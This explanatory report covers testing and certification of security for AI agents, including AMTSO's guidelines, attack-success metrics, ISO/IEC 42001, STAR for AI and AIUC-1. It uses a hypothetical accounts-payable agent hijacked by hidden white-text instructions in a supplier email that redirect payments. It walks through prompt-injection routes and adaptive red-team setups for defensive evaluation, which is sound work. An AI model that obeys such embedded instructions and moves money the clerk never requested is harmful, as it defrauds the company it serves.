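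The table shows what a customer could require for the accounts-payable agent until such a baseline exists. The numbers are examples, and a company with larger payments might want higher ones.

| What to fix | Example for accounts payable |
|---|---|
| Attacker effort | Two experienced testers for five days, and an automated attacker running on a named model. Both know the agent's tools and instructions. |
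| Adaptive attacks | Attackers see the agent's tool calls after each attempt and may revise the email. The final count uses invoices that they have not seen before. |
| Number of attempts | Up to 100 attempts in each of 60 scenarios, with results after 1, 10 and 100. |
| Tools | The same tools, permissions, filters and approval steps as in daily use. |
| Model version | The exact versions and settings of the model and the agent host, with a new test after any change. |
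| Success | Any payment or change of bank details that the clerk did not request, even if the agent reports it. Task success appears beside it. |

Both the automated attacker and the agent need version numbers. If a vendor tests this year's agent with last year's attacker, the agent may seem to have improved only because the attacker was weak. To show improvement, a vendor should run the old and new agents against the same attacker, then run the new agent against the best attacker available.

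The report should also state the results by scenario, because the attempts within a scenario build on one another and don't count as separate trials. If all 6,000 attempts across the 60 scenarios failed, there would be only 60 trials, too few for a vendor to claim an ASR below 0.05%. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what the agent will meet, the result could show only that such an attacker would succeed in no more than about 5% of similar scenarios.

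## How are products that protect agents tested?

A company can also buy a separate product to guard its agent. The manufacturer might put a filter between the agent host and the model to screen suppliers' emails, or install software that checks every call to the payment tool. An attack on a guarded agent may fail because the product stopped it, because the model ignored the email, or because the email would never have worked. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* are meant to separate these cases so that a buyer can see how much harm the product itself prevents.

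### Authors, status and scope

AMTSO (2026) released version 0.1 of the guidelines in June and took comments from members and the public until 20 July. Its newest working group had written the draft "at speed over the last few months". In early July, AMTSO (2026) said that some members were already running trials. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists 2 September 2026 as the date the organisation adopted and published the guidelines, and AMTSO (2026) confirmed the approval two days later. A contract should therefore cite the September text rather than version 0.1. The June draft sets out the procedure in detail, but the working group may have changed some of it after the comments.

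Of the fourteen people who contributed to the June draft, seven work for testing companies, one is an individual member, and six work for companies that sell security products (three at Gen Digital and one each at Avira, F-Secure and OPSWAT). Avira belongs to Gen Digital, so that group employs four of the fourteen. It also has a direct interest in the subject, since its *Norton Launches AI Agent Protection in Norton 360* advertises a product of the kind the guidelines cover.

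AMTSO covers any product that claims to protect agents, including proxies in front of the model, libraries inside the agent, browser components and features of the agent platform. NSS Labs, a testing company, has a narrower method that covers only products that work outside the model, application or agent, so a library built into the agent host would probably not qualify.

The draft excludes tests of a model's own resistance to jailbreaks and attacks on training that involve no agent behaviour. It also excludes attacks that overload AI infrastructure, and ordinary email or antivirus testing unless the vendor presents it as protection for agents. So a good result would not show that the accounts-payable agent could keep working through a flood of requests.

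### Choosing what to test

The tester starts with what the vendor claims the product does, because a product sold to protect browser assistants needs different tests from one that monitors agents connected to a company's databases. A product earns credit for stopping a harm covered by its claim at any point. If one product deletes the hidden line from the supplier's email and another lets the model read it but blocks the payment, AMTSO would score them equally. This is fair to different designs because the finance department loses no money in either case.

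The same rule lets a vendor avoid being marked down for a weakness by claiming less. A product that does not claim to inspect images is not marked down for missing an instruction in a scanned invoice, although many invoices arrive as scans. Two products could both stop 90% of attacks even if one faced much harder tests, so a buyer has to compare the claims before the scores.

Next, the tester chooses scenarios. A usable one specifies the legitimate task, the malicious instruction, the tools available to the agent, the harm expected, and the point at which the product could reasonably step in. AMTSO also wants each scenario classified by attack route, target, environment, type of harm, severity and the capabilities it requires. It lists five attack routes in order of importance, and testers who cannot cover them all should start at the top:

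1. Direct input from a user
2. Content that the agent retrieves
3. Tools, extensions and MCP servers
4. Harmful outbound actions, such as sending data to a stranger
5. Memory and the spread of instructions between agents

For accounts payable, the second route should probably come first, because any stranger can email the agent but only employees can type into it. A tester could justify that change under the draft, which also ties the choice of scenarios to realistic harm.

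Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of attacks may hide repeats of the same one, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If 80 of a tester's 120 emails announced a change of bank in white text, the overall result would mostly measure how well the product handles that one trick. AMTSO asks for results by category, which are more useful than an overall result.

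### The baseline run

Before judging the product, the tester runs every scenario without it as a baseline, and also checks that the agent completes the legitimate task when nobody attacks it. A scenario that causes no harm in the baseline run is not a valid test of prevention, but it can still serve as a harmless control.

Scenarios can also stop working from one day to the next. The server meant to receive stolen data may be unreachable, a malicious tool may no longer register, or an update may have made the model ignore the email. The tester can replace the attacker's server with a safe imitation, as long as the imitation shows whether the harm would have occurred. AMTSO considers it stronger practice to repeat the baseline run after the protected runs. If an attack that worked on Monday fails without the product on Friday, the product may not have caused all the failures in between.

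This step is difficult when the model resists most attacks. If a model follows one hostile email in 200, a set of 120 scenarios would probably contain at most one valid scenario. The tester could spend time writing stronger attacks for that model, or switch to a weaker model that may fail in different ways from the manufacturer's own.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a test plan from March, has no such rule. It includes a quick check that each product intercepts traffic and records events, but no step in which the attacks run without the product. A product could therefore score points for blocking an email that would have had no effect anyway. The plan also uses "baseline" in another sense, with "baseline configuration" meaning the vendor's recommended default settings. It excludes standalone firewalls for agents and MCP, which AMTSO's guidelines cover.

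### Resetting and repeating

Between independent scenarios, the tester resets not only the agent's memory but also the conversation, the files, the test database and the tools.

Tests of some attacks need to preserve the product's memory between stages. Suppose an MCP server offers the agent a harmless payment tool and two weeks later changes the tool's default account. A security product may detect the danger only because it has a record of the original version. If the tester wipes the product's memory between the two stages, AMTSO wants the tester to state in the report that the test did not cover this kind of learning.

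The tester also repeats runs and reports the spread of outcomes, with a margin of error. The draft doesn't specify how many times to repeat a run or how to combine the results into one verdict. If a product stops the diverted payment in nine runs out of ten, its vendor might list the scenario as prevented, while a finance director would be more interested in the run where it failed. Reporting the number of successes and failures separately avoids this disagreement.

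### Six outcomes

AMTSO sorts the results into six outcomes, illustrated here with the supplier's email.

| Outcome | Meaning | In accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stops or materially disrupts the harm | The product blocks the payment to the new account |
| Detected but not prevented | The product identifies the attack, but the harm still happens | The security team gets an alert after the money has gone |
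| Model refusal | The model refuses, and nothing shows that the product caused it | The model declines to use the new account, and the product's log is empty |
| Model recognition | The model remarks that something looks suspicious, but the product does nothing and the harm happens | The agent notes that the email is odd and pays the new account anyway |
| Missed | The harm happens without any relevant action by the product | The agent pays the new account, and nobody notices |
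| Inconclusive | The tester cannot determine what happened | The payment log is missing or contradicts the agent's own record |

The tester should trust evidence such as tool-call records, network traffic and the state of the test ledger over the vendor's word. This matters most for products that report only totals, because a count of "threats stopped" does not show whether a particular payment went through.

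The first row is more generous than it looks because requiring a person's approval counts as prevention. A product that asked the clerk to confirm every payment to a new account could score very well, even if the clerk would have approved them all. AMTSO partly addresses this by asking that reports separate automatic blocking from approval by a user, and describe whether the prompt gives a reasonable person enough information to decide. A buyer should check that split before relying on the total.

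A refusal by the model does not count toward the product's score because the customer would have had it without buying the product. Counting refusals would also give the same product a higher score when the tester paired it with a model that refused more often. Companies buy these products largely for when the model fails. If an update made the model less likely to refuse, the refusals could disappear even though the product had not changed.

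The exception is a refusal that the tester can show the product caused. For example, a product might mark the supplier's email as untrusted before the model reads it, and the model might refuse because of that warning. The tester would need evidence, such as a record of the warning and a comparison with runs that lacked it.

### One test, several percentages

Suppose a tester prepares 120 scenarios for a product that the manufacturer is considering. In the baseline run, 90 cause harm and 30 do not. The tester then switches the product on and reruns the 90 valid scenarios.

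| Outcome with the product on | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Prevented | 60 |
| Detected but not prevented | 10 |
| Model refusal | 12 |
| Model recognition | 0 |
| Missed | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 3 |

The product prevented harm in 60 of 90 valid scenarios, a prevention rate of 67%. A vendor could advertise 102 out of 120, or 85%, by also crediting the product with the 12 refusals and the 30 invalid scenarios, which the manufacturer's agent had come through unharmed without the product. The extra 18 percentage points come entirely from attacks that the product did nothing to stop.

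A vendor can also raise the figure less obviously, by leaving scenarios out of the total. The draft forbids crediting refusals to the product, but it does not say whether they stay in the total. Without the 12 refusals and the 3 inconclusive scenarios, the rate would be 60 out of 75, or 80%. That is a defensible measure of how the product performs when the model doesn't refuse, but it isn't comparable with a rival's 67% calculated from all the valid scenarios. If a report gives the six counts, readers can calculate either rate.

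The finance director may care more about the harm that remains. The attacker succeeded in 15 of the 90 scenarios: the 10 that the product only detected and the 5 that it missed. If the attacker also succeeded in the 3 inconclusive scenarios, the total is 18, so between 17% and 20% of the valid attacks succeeded. The draft allows testers to count all scenarios equally, whatever their severity, so those 15 could have caused small overpayments or lost the whole month's budget.

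Even the 67% depends on how carefully the tester ran the baseline. All 12 of the refused attacks had worked without the product. If the tester ran the baseline only once, chance is the most likely reason the model later refused them, because a scenario that works half the time may succeed in the baseline run and fail in the next. The model might also have refused some of the 60 prevented attacks if the product had not acted first. The tester can check by running the 90 scenarios again without the product. If about a dozen fail, chance would explain the refusals. If all 90 still cause harm, the product may have influenced the model in a way that its log does not record.

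SecureIQLab's scoring would produce yet another result. A product gets 100% for blocking an attack and logging it, 75% for blocking without logging, 25% for logging without blocking, and 0% for doing neither. If the product logged all 60 prevented attacks and every scenario had equal weight, it would score about 69%. The scale doesn't cover refusals by the model. Counting the 12 refusals as attacks blocked without a log would raise the score to about 79%.

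F5 reports that its AI Guardrails product blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs, or 98.36%, in a test by SecureIQLab. This rate alone does not show how many of the inputs would have harmed an unprotected agent. The test covered ten categories, including toxic output and harmful content, where the product scored above 99.6%. A manufacturer worried about diverted payments would need the results for indirect prompt injection against an agent with a payment tool.

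One good argument for reporting the invalid scenarios as well is that a hostile email that has no effect on today's model might work on next year's, and a product that blocks it now would be useful then. But the tester should list those blocks separately, because nobody knows yet whether they will prevent a loss.

### False positives and delays

Testers also run legitimate work that resembles an attack, because a product that blocked every payment would have a prevention rate of 100%. They count the false positives, which are the cases where the product treats this work as malicious. AMTSO's examples include an authorised bulk export, a summary of a web page about security, and the registration of a normal tool from a trusted server. In accounts payable, the tester might add a supplier who really has changed banks and a colleague's email that quotes a fraudulent message as a warning.

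SecureIQLab's plan has eight such scenarios in addition to its 24 attacks. One checks whether the product mistakes invoice or order numbers for passwords, and another checks whether it treats any 16-digit number as a payment card. Either mistake could stop an accounts department's ordinary work.

A small false positive rate can cause a lot of trouble because attacks are rare. Suppose the manufacturer makes 3,000 legitimate payments a month and the product wrongly blocks 2% of them, which is 60 a month or 720 a year. If the manufacturer receives 20 hostile emails a year and the product stops every one, its staff will see 36 false alarms for each real attack. They may well start releasing blocked payments without checking them. AMTSO asks testers to keep false positives out of the combined attack score and, where useful, to break them down by type of work and severity.

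Delay also matters for a product that every request must pass through. AMTSO suggests timing the work with the product off, with it only monitoring, and with blocking or approval switched on. A two-second check might annoy someone chatting with an assistant but would hardly matter for a weekly payment run. Waiting for a clerk's approval is a different kind of delay, which an average in seconds would hide.

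### Changing models and artificial surroundings

The 67% applies to one version of the product working with one model, one agent host and one set of permissions, and may no longer hold after any of them is updated. *The times, they are a-changing* (Liles, 2026) proposes continuous independent testing with repeatable evidence, and adds that researchers still have to establish what works and what it would cost to sustain. Liles writes for Cisco, which sells security products, but the case for more frequent testing is sound. At a minimum, the manufacturer could rerun a few dozen scenarios after each model update, with and without the product.

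Invented data and servers also limit what a test can show, and AMTSO asks testers to disclose what they simulated. Simulation probably distorts false-positive results more than attack results, because a tester can write a realistic hostile email but can hardly reproduce the odd formats, old disputes and mixed languages of a real accounts mailbox. The manufacturer could check for false positives by running the product in monitoring mode on its own mail for a month and counting the payments the product would have blocked.

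### Who supplies the attacks and who pays

Vendors may contribute scenarios, and they know which attacks their products stop. Suppose the vendor contributed 30 of the 90 valid scenarios and its product prevented all 30. The product would then have prevented only 30 of the other 60, so its rate on independent scenarios would be 50%, compared with 67% overall. AMTSO tells testers not to give any one vendor's scenarios disproportionate weight and to report the sources of scenarios "where feasible". A buyer should insist on knowing the sources, since the rate on independent scenarios can't be calculated without them.

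The draft is not obviously lenient, despite its mix of authors. Vendors lose points under the rules on refusals and baseline runs, and the preference for observable evidence makes it harder for them to rely on their own dashboards. The questions the draft leaves open suit vendors better, including the total used to calculate the prevention rate, the number of repeated runs and the treatment of approval prompts. Testing companies also have reasons to leave these open, because fixed rules would make their work more expensive and their methods less distinctive.

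F5 states that it engaged SecureIQLab to test AI Guardrails. SecureIQLab's March plan instead describes a test that the laboratory funded itself, although vendors can buy the right to use the results in marketing. Vendors also see their results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them. This catches errors, but a vendor has little reason to report an error in its own favour, so corrections are likely to raise scores more often than they lower them. SecureIQLab applies any scoring adjustment to all vendors, which limits the advantage a vendor gains from a dispute.

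The name AMTSO on a test report can refer to either its Testing Protocol Standard or its agent guidelines. Under the standard, a laboratory gives public notice of a test, treats products equally, and discloses its funding and conflicts of interest. SecureIQLab designed its March plan to comply with the standard, but the plan predates the agent guidelines and does not use their six outcomes. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an "AMTSO-compliant" test that credited its product for harmless emails, so buyers should ask which document the claim refers to.

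## What does a certificate or maturity rating show?

A vendor may offer a certificate or maturity rating, with or without a test report, as evidence that its agent is secure. Either can be based on any of four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What somebody looked at | What it could show about accounts payable |
|---|---|---|
| Management system certificate | How the organisation makes, records and reviews decisions about AI | The company assesses an agent's risks before putting it to use |
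| Attestation against a control list | Whether particular safeguards exist, and sometimes whether they worked over a period | Large payments need approval, and an auditor sampled the approvals |
| Technical test | How one version of a product behaved under stated conditions | Hostile emails diverted 3 payments in 500 attempts |
| Self-assessed maturity | The organisation's own view of its practices | The security team rates its oversight of agents at 2 out of 3 |

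Most schemes mix these, so a buyer has to find out which parts rest on an outsider's work.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. Auditors from an accredited certification body read the documents, interview staff and check records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each year between main audits. startiso's *Module 5*, an unsigned training course, says a surveillance audit takes 30–40% as many days as the main on-site audit. It lists changes to the management system among the topics auditors always cover.

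The certification audit does not include an attack on the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, notes that the standard requires reliability testing but sets no passing score. The standard's control on verification and validation directs organisations to define and document their own measures but prescribes none. A company could therefore test its accounts-payable agent with ten hostile emails, record that two of them diverted a payment, formally accept the risk and perhaps still conform to the standard.

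*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contrasts this kind of certificate with an assurance engagement on a single system, in which the auditor checks whether that system kept to its mandate. For the accounts-payable agent, the mandate might be to pay only accounts already on a supplier's record, and one payment to any other account would be a finding. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might never look at that payment. A vendor's certificate also covers the vendor's decisions but not the manufacturer's approval rule.

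### STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme for AI services. It uses the alliance's AI Controls Matrix as its control list and publishes the results in a public registry. At Level 1, the provider answers a questionnaire about its own controls, which has 320 questions according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co. The provider can also seek a badge called Valid-AI-ted, for which an AI service analyses the answers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The service does not examine the agent, so a vendor might still earn the badge by convincingly describing an approval step it had never built.

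Level 2 brings in outside assessors, but what they assess has changed. At its launch on 20 November 2025, Level 2 consisted of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the questionnaire and the automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Outside assessors certified the management system, while software scored the company's own account of its AI controls. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* now lists several routes. A company can extend an ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an ISO/IEC 27001 certification (the older standard for managing information security) or a SOC 2 engagement, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls. The assessment then covers controls from the matrix itself. Two vendors with the same Level 2 badge may have gone through quite different assessments, so a buyer should ask for the route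 and date behind it.

Trout and colleagues describe STAR for AI as much more detailed than ISO/IEC 42001 on technical safeguards. But like that standard, it requires reliability tests without setting a passing score, so a listing does not show how often a hostile email would succeed against an agent.

### AIUC-1 and its issuer

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in 2025. It has more than 50 controls. Sensiba, one of the scheme's auditors, reports that before AIUC issues a certificate, an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI, another auditor, assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. The audit is annual, and the technical tests are quarterly.

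| | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Management system | Controls on an AI service | An agent and the controls around it |
| Assessor | Accredited certification body | The provider at Level 1, an outside assessor at Level 2 | Auditor accredited by AIUC, with AIUC running the tests |
| Frequency | Usually a three-year cycle with yearly checks | At Level 2, presumably that of the audit it extends | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |
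| Attacks on the agent | None by the auditor | Testing required, no pass mark | Yes, with a pass mark |

Much of this comparison comes from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC. They do call AIUC-1 rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target" because AIUC revises it every quarter.

AIUC-1 is the most relevant of the three to the supplier's email because of its attack tests. But "thousands of prompts" could mean thousands of lines typed into a chat window. The manufacturer would need to know whether any attacks arrived by email, whether the agent had a payment tool during the tests, and whether the attackers could adapt their methods.

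The security executive Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, raises further concerns. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to a description of the process published by the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC staff also help applicants find and close gaps before the audit, which means AIUC tests agents that its own staff helped prepare.

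Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. That argument has a respectable precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Insurers and retailers still value its mark. How well the argument applies to AIUC depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. Certificates that are easy to get also bring a start-up customers immediately, while the resulting claims may arrive years later.

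In October 2026 the AICPA, the US accountants' institute that governs SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established profession, but AIUC still has an interest in insuring the agents it certifies.

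### Maturity ratings

OWASP's maturity model, published on 3 June 2026, is a tool for companies to rate themselves. Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, describes a grid with two scales. One sorts deployments into six types:

- AT0: tools that staff use without approval
- AT1: assistants embedded in a vendor's product
- AT2: AI platforms that use the company's data but cannot run arbitrary code
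- AT3: agents that staff configure on low-code platforms
- AT4: agents that write and run code
- AT5: custom agents built in-house

The other scale rates governance from 0 to 3. At level 0 the company has not recognised that agents bring their own risks, and at level 1 it runs pilots without defined limits. Level 2 requires written policies and a person's involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring and kill switches. Each cell of the grid is green, yellow or red, and red means governance is too weak for that type of agent. In that case, the company should add controls or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

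Reducing permissions is good advice for accounts payable, but the grid is a poor guide to when the manufacturer needs to do it. A purchased agent connected to the manufacturer's mailbox and accounting system would probably be AT2. An in-house agent that only books meeting rooms would be AT5, although it could do far less damage than the purchased one. The types mostly reflect who built the agent and whether it runs code, so the manufacturer has to consider separately whether an agent can move money.

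*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from October 2026, rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". It lists 40 capabilities, such as keeping a run within limits and controlling consequential actions. An assessor rates each capability from 0 to 3 and grades the evidence separately, from E1 for documentation to E5b for independent testing. An approval step that appears only in the accounts-payable agent's manual would therefore count for less than one that an outside tester had tried to bypass. A release can earn up to two stripes from documents and code, but a higher rating requires evidence of how safely it behaves in actual runs.

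Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public repositories of agent code, using AI models as judges and no evidence from running the code. Seventeen releases earned one stripe and one earned two. The other twelve got no level because the judges had not seen the files they needed. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different selection of evidence. An assessor's choice of files can therefore affect the result as much as the rules do, and human audits may have the same problem. The researchers revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not yet validated the levels, so buyers should not require a number of stripes in a contract. The model's separate grade for evidence is still worth adopting.

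### The accounts-payable agent, before and after a change

Suppose the vendor or the manufacturer had used each scheme shortly before the supplier's email arrived.

| Scheme | What it would have established before the attack | What remains valid after a change of model, tools or permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certified organisation had procedures for assessing and testing its AI | The certificate, including any finding that a procedure for such changes exists |
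| STAR for AI | Certain controls existed, according to the provider (Level 1) or an assessor (Level 2) | Findings on controls that the change did not affect |
| AIUC-1 | The submitted version met the pass mark against AIUC's attacks, and an auditor had examined its controls | Findings on unaffected controls, but no attack results until the next test |
| OWASP model | The company considered its governance strong enough, or too weak, for this type of agent | Little, until the company rates the agent again |
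| AgentStripes | One release had certain capabilities, with a grade for the evidence of each | Nothing about a new release until somebody rates it |

Only the attack tests in AIUC-1, or evidence from runs in AgentStripes, could have revealed beforehand that the agent would follow instructions written in white text in an email. They would have done so only if the testers had tried something similar on an agent with comparable tools.

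The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate stays valid after a change of model because it doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. AIUC-1 results go out of date faster because they contain more information about the agent. If the vendor changed the model the day after a quarterly test, the agent could complete about 13 weekly payment runs before the next test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

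Changes in permissions are harder to catch because the manufacturer makes many of them itself, and the vendor's auditor may never hear of them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes how financial companies gradually relax confirmation rules until an agent is acting alone under governance meant for a cautious pilot project. If the finance department raised its approval threshold from 500 dollars to 5,000 and later to 50,000, each step might seem too small to justify a new assessment.

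### What buyers and insurers gain

The best argument for certificates is that buyers cannot test everything themselves. The attack test suggested earlier for the accounts-payable agent took two testers five days. A company with 40 such suppliers would need 400 days of testers' time to repeat it for each one, and many vendors would refuse access to their systems. One credible audit that 40 customers can read is much cheaper, and it gives a small customer evidence it could not obtain alone.

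Insurers have a similar problem. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. A certificate lets an underwriter sort applications faster and gives insurer and applicant a common list of safeguards to verify. Regular attack tests could also help insurers set premiums while claims data is scarce. Cyber insurers already offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security.

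Insurers can also use a certificate against the policyholder. In cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented certification can lead to a coverage dispute, and Trout and colleagues expect standards for agents to work the same way. A manufacturer that gave its agent a new payment tool outside the certified scope might learn only when it filed a claim that the change had put its cover in doubt. The policy itself may also be unclear. In August 2026 insurers were still working out whether an autonomous AI system fits their definitions of a cyber attacker and who is liable for its actions, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

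The main objection to certificates is that people read too much into them. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) points out that a system can produce logs, dashboards and records of human review and still fail to stop an unauthorised payment before it takes effect. A control's title may also not show how well the control works. For example, AIUC-1's control B006 is meant to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but Joshi and colleagues note that the standard does not specify the enforcement mechanism, so a certified agent might rely on an instruction to the model instead of a check in the payment tool.

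It is also unclear whether certified companies have fewer incidents with agents. We know of no comparison of certified and uncertified companies, and AIUC-1 is too new for one to show much. The closest evidence is a German survey, cited by Trout and colleagues, in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may have helped, but insurers also choose whom to cover, and insured companies may have been more careful to begin with. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security.

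The evidence on self-assessment is discouraging. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders at large organisations, sponsored by the security company RSA. Among leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organisation, 49% reported an incident involving one, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that companies may have become more confident after responding to an incident, or that their confidence exceeds their control. Confident companies might also notice more of what goes wrong, or run more agents, since incidents became more common as the number of agents rose. Under any of these explanations, an underwriter who gave a discount for a high self-rating would often be giving it to companies with a worse record.

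### Claims that somebody can check

A buyer can get more from any of these schemes by asking for narrower claims than "our agent is secure." Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an agent must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

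A usable claim would be that in March, under version 3 of the payment policy, a finance employee approved every payment to a new account before the agent made it. An auditor would check this by comparing the bank's statement with the approval system's log. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every such payment to an entry in the log. One such payment with no matching entry in a complete log would contradict the claim. If the log for the day of a payment were missing, the auditor would have to report that the claim can't be decided and say which record is needed.

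The agent's own log is not enough for this, even if every entry is digitally signed, because a signature cannot reveal an entry the agent never wrote. In an example Zhao constructed, a signed log passed every check and listed three emails, but the company's mail gateway had delivered four from the agent's account.

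## Do common standards reduce fragmentation across security programmes?

A company that sells an accounts-payable agent may have to prove that the same approval step works to an auditor, an insurer and 40 customers, each with its own questions. Customers, in turn, have trouble comparing two vendors that describe and test the same step differently. Common standards could reduce this fragmentation, but several new frameworks appeared in 2026, and companies now have to compare them with the old ones.

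### The case for common standards

A shared supplier questionnaire is the most obvious way to reduce repeated work. If each of the 40 customers sends 100 questions of its own, the vendor has to write 4,000 answers, many of them about the same controls. If every customer accepted the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire instead, the vendor would answer 320 questions once, which is less work than answering separate questionnaires from four or more customers. The customers could also compare vendors' answers line by line.

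Shared test methods would make test reports comparable in the same way. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. Specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh for importance. The paper also recommends harmonised terminology and technical standards with measurable baselines, but neither was among the ten priorities the experts rated most important. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which red-teams and audits AI systems, and they disclose that such standards could expand the company's market.

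Common standards could also let auditors reuse evidence. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, formed the Appia Foundation in June 2026 to write specifications for this purpose. Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation launches Appia Foundation to build standardised specifcations for AI* explains that once a supplier has shown that its component conforms to the specifications, companies further down the supply chain can use the same evidence. The developer of the model behind the accounts-payable agent could supply evidence about the model, and the vendor would add evidence about the agent host and the tools. But the tools and permissions the vendor adds also affect how often an attack succeeds, so the customer would still need a test of the whole agent.

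Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, expects Appia to lower costs but gives no figure. Appia's members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which would undergo fewer assessments, and Nemko, which sells testing and certification.

Finally, security products could exchange data. An email filter might detect the hidden line in the supplier's email a minute after the agent has read it. If the filter could alert the company's identity service, that service could cut off the agent's access to the payment tool in time. The two products often come from different vendors, so they need an agreed way to send the alert.

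### How crosswalks work

An easier way to reduce duplicate work is to keep all the frameworks and write crosswalks that match their requirements. Experts would have to write 15 crosswalks (6 × 5 / 2) to connect six frameworks directly to one another, but only six if they mapped each framework to a shared reference. For ten frameworks, the numbers are 45 and 10.

The difference grows when frameworks change. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. If AIUC-1 were one of the six frameworks, each revision would affect five direct crosswalks, which would mean 20 reviews a year, compared with four with a shared reference. A change to the shared reference would affect all six mappings, so the reference should be a text that seldom changes.

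SP 800-53 is the most likely candidate for a common standard. NIST's National Online Informative References programme encourages experts to map other documents to NIST's and displays the mappings in one place. Outsiders publish mappings too. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* rates how well SP 800-53 covers each of the 243 objectives in that version of the matrix. Average coverage is 74.4%, but only 37 objectives reach the top band of 85% or higher. These percentages are expert judgements, and the Cloud Security Alliance has since released version 1.1 of the matrix.

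A shared reference can also create false matches. Suppose one of its controls covers both logging and approving payments, but one framework requires only logging and another only approval. Both requirements map correctly to that control, so a search through the reference would connect them even though they don't overlap.

Many crosswalks can't show this problem because they record only that two items are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for recording how they are related. In one style, based on set theory, the mapper records whether the first requirement equals the second, is a subset or superset of it, intersects with it, or has no relationship to it. The mapper also states whether the comparison concerns the wording, the meaning, or the result of carrying out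 the two requirements.

### One requirement through a published crosswalk

Scarfone and colleagues reproduce an access requirement in NIST's crosswalk from its Cybersecurity Framework to its Privacy Framework. The crosswalk uses version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST replaced in 2024.

| | Cybersecurity Framework, PR.AC | Privacy Framework, PR.AC-P |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation protects | Physical and logical assets, and associated facilities | Data and devices |
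| Who or what may have access | Authorised users, processes and devices | Authorised individuals, processes and devices |
| Risk it takes into account | Unauthorised access to authorised activities and transactions | Unauthorised access |

NIST labels the pair "intersects with" based on the results of carrying out the two requirements. Suppose the manufacturer's privacy team has good evidence for PR.AC-P, namely a list of every person and process that can open the supplier records, which a manager reviews each quarter. The accounts-payable agent is on the list because it needs those records.

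A security auditor using a plain crosswalk might accept the same list as evidence for PR.AC. It would be poor evidence, because PR.AC also mentions transactions, which include payments. In the attack through the supplier's email, the agent was allowed to open the records, but it then made a payment that nobody at the company wanted. The match therefore leaves out the part of the requirement most relevant to the attack.

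An auditor can tell from the label "intersects with" that something is missing, but not what it is, and software can't work that out from the label either. Scarfone and colleagues provide rules for automatically converting "equal", "subset" and "superset" into a more informative style of mapping, but an expert has to reread both texts to convert "intersects with".

Partial matches between frameworks are common. Bregkou reports how the 247 objectives in version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix compare with five other frameworks, including one from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

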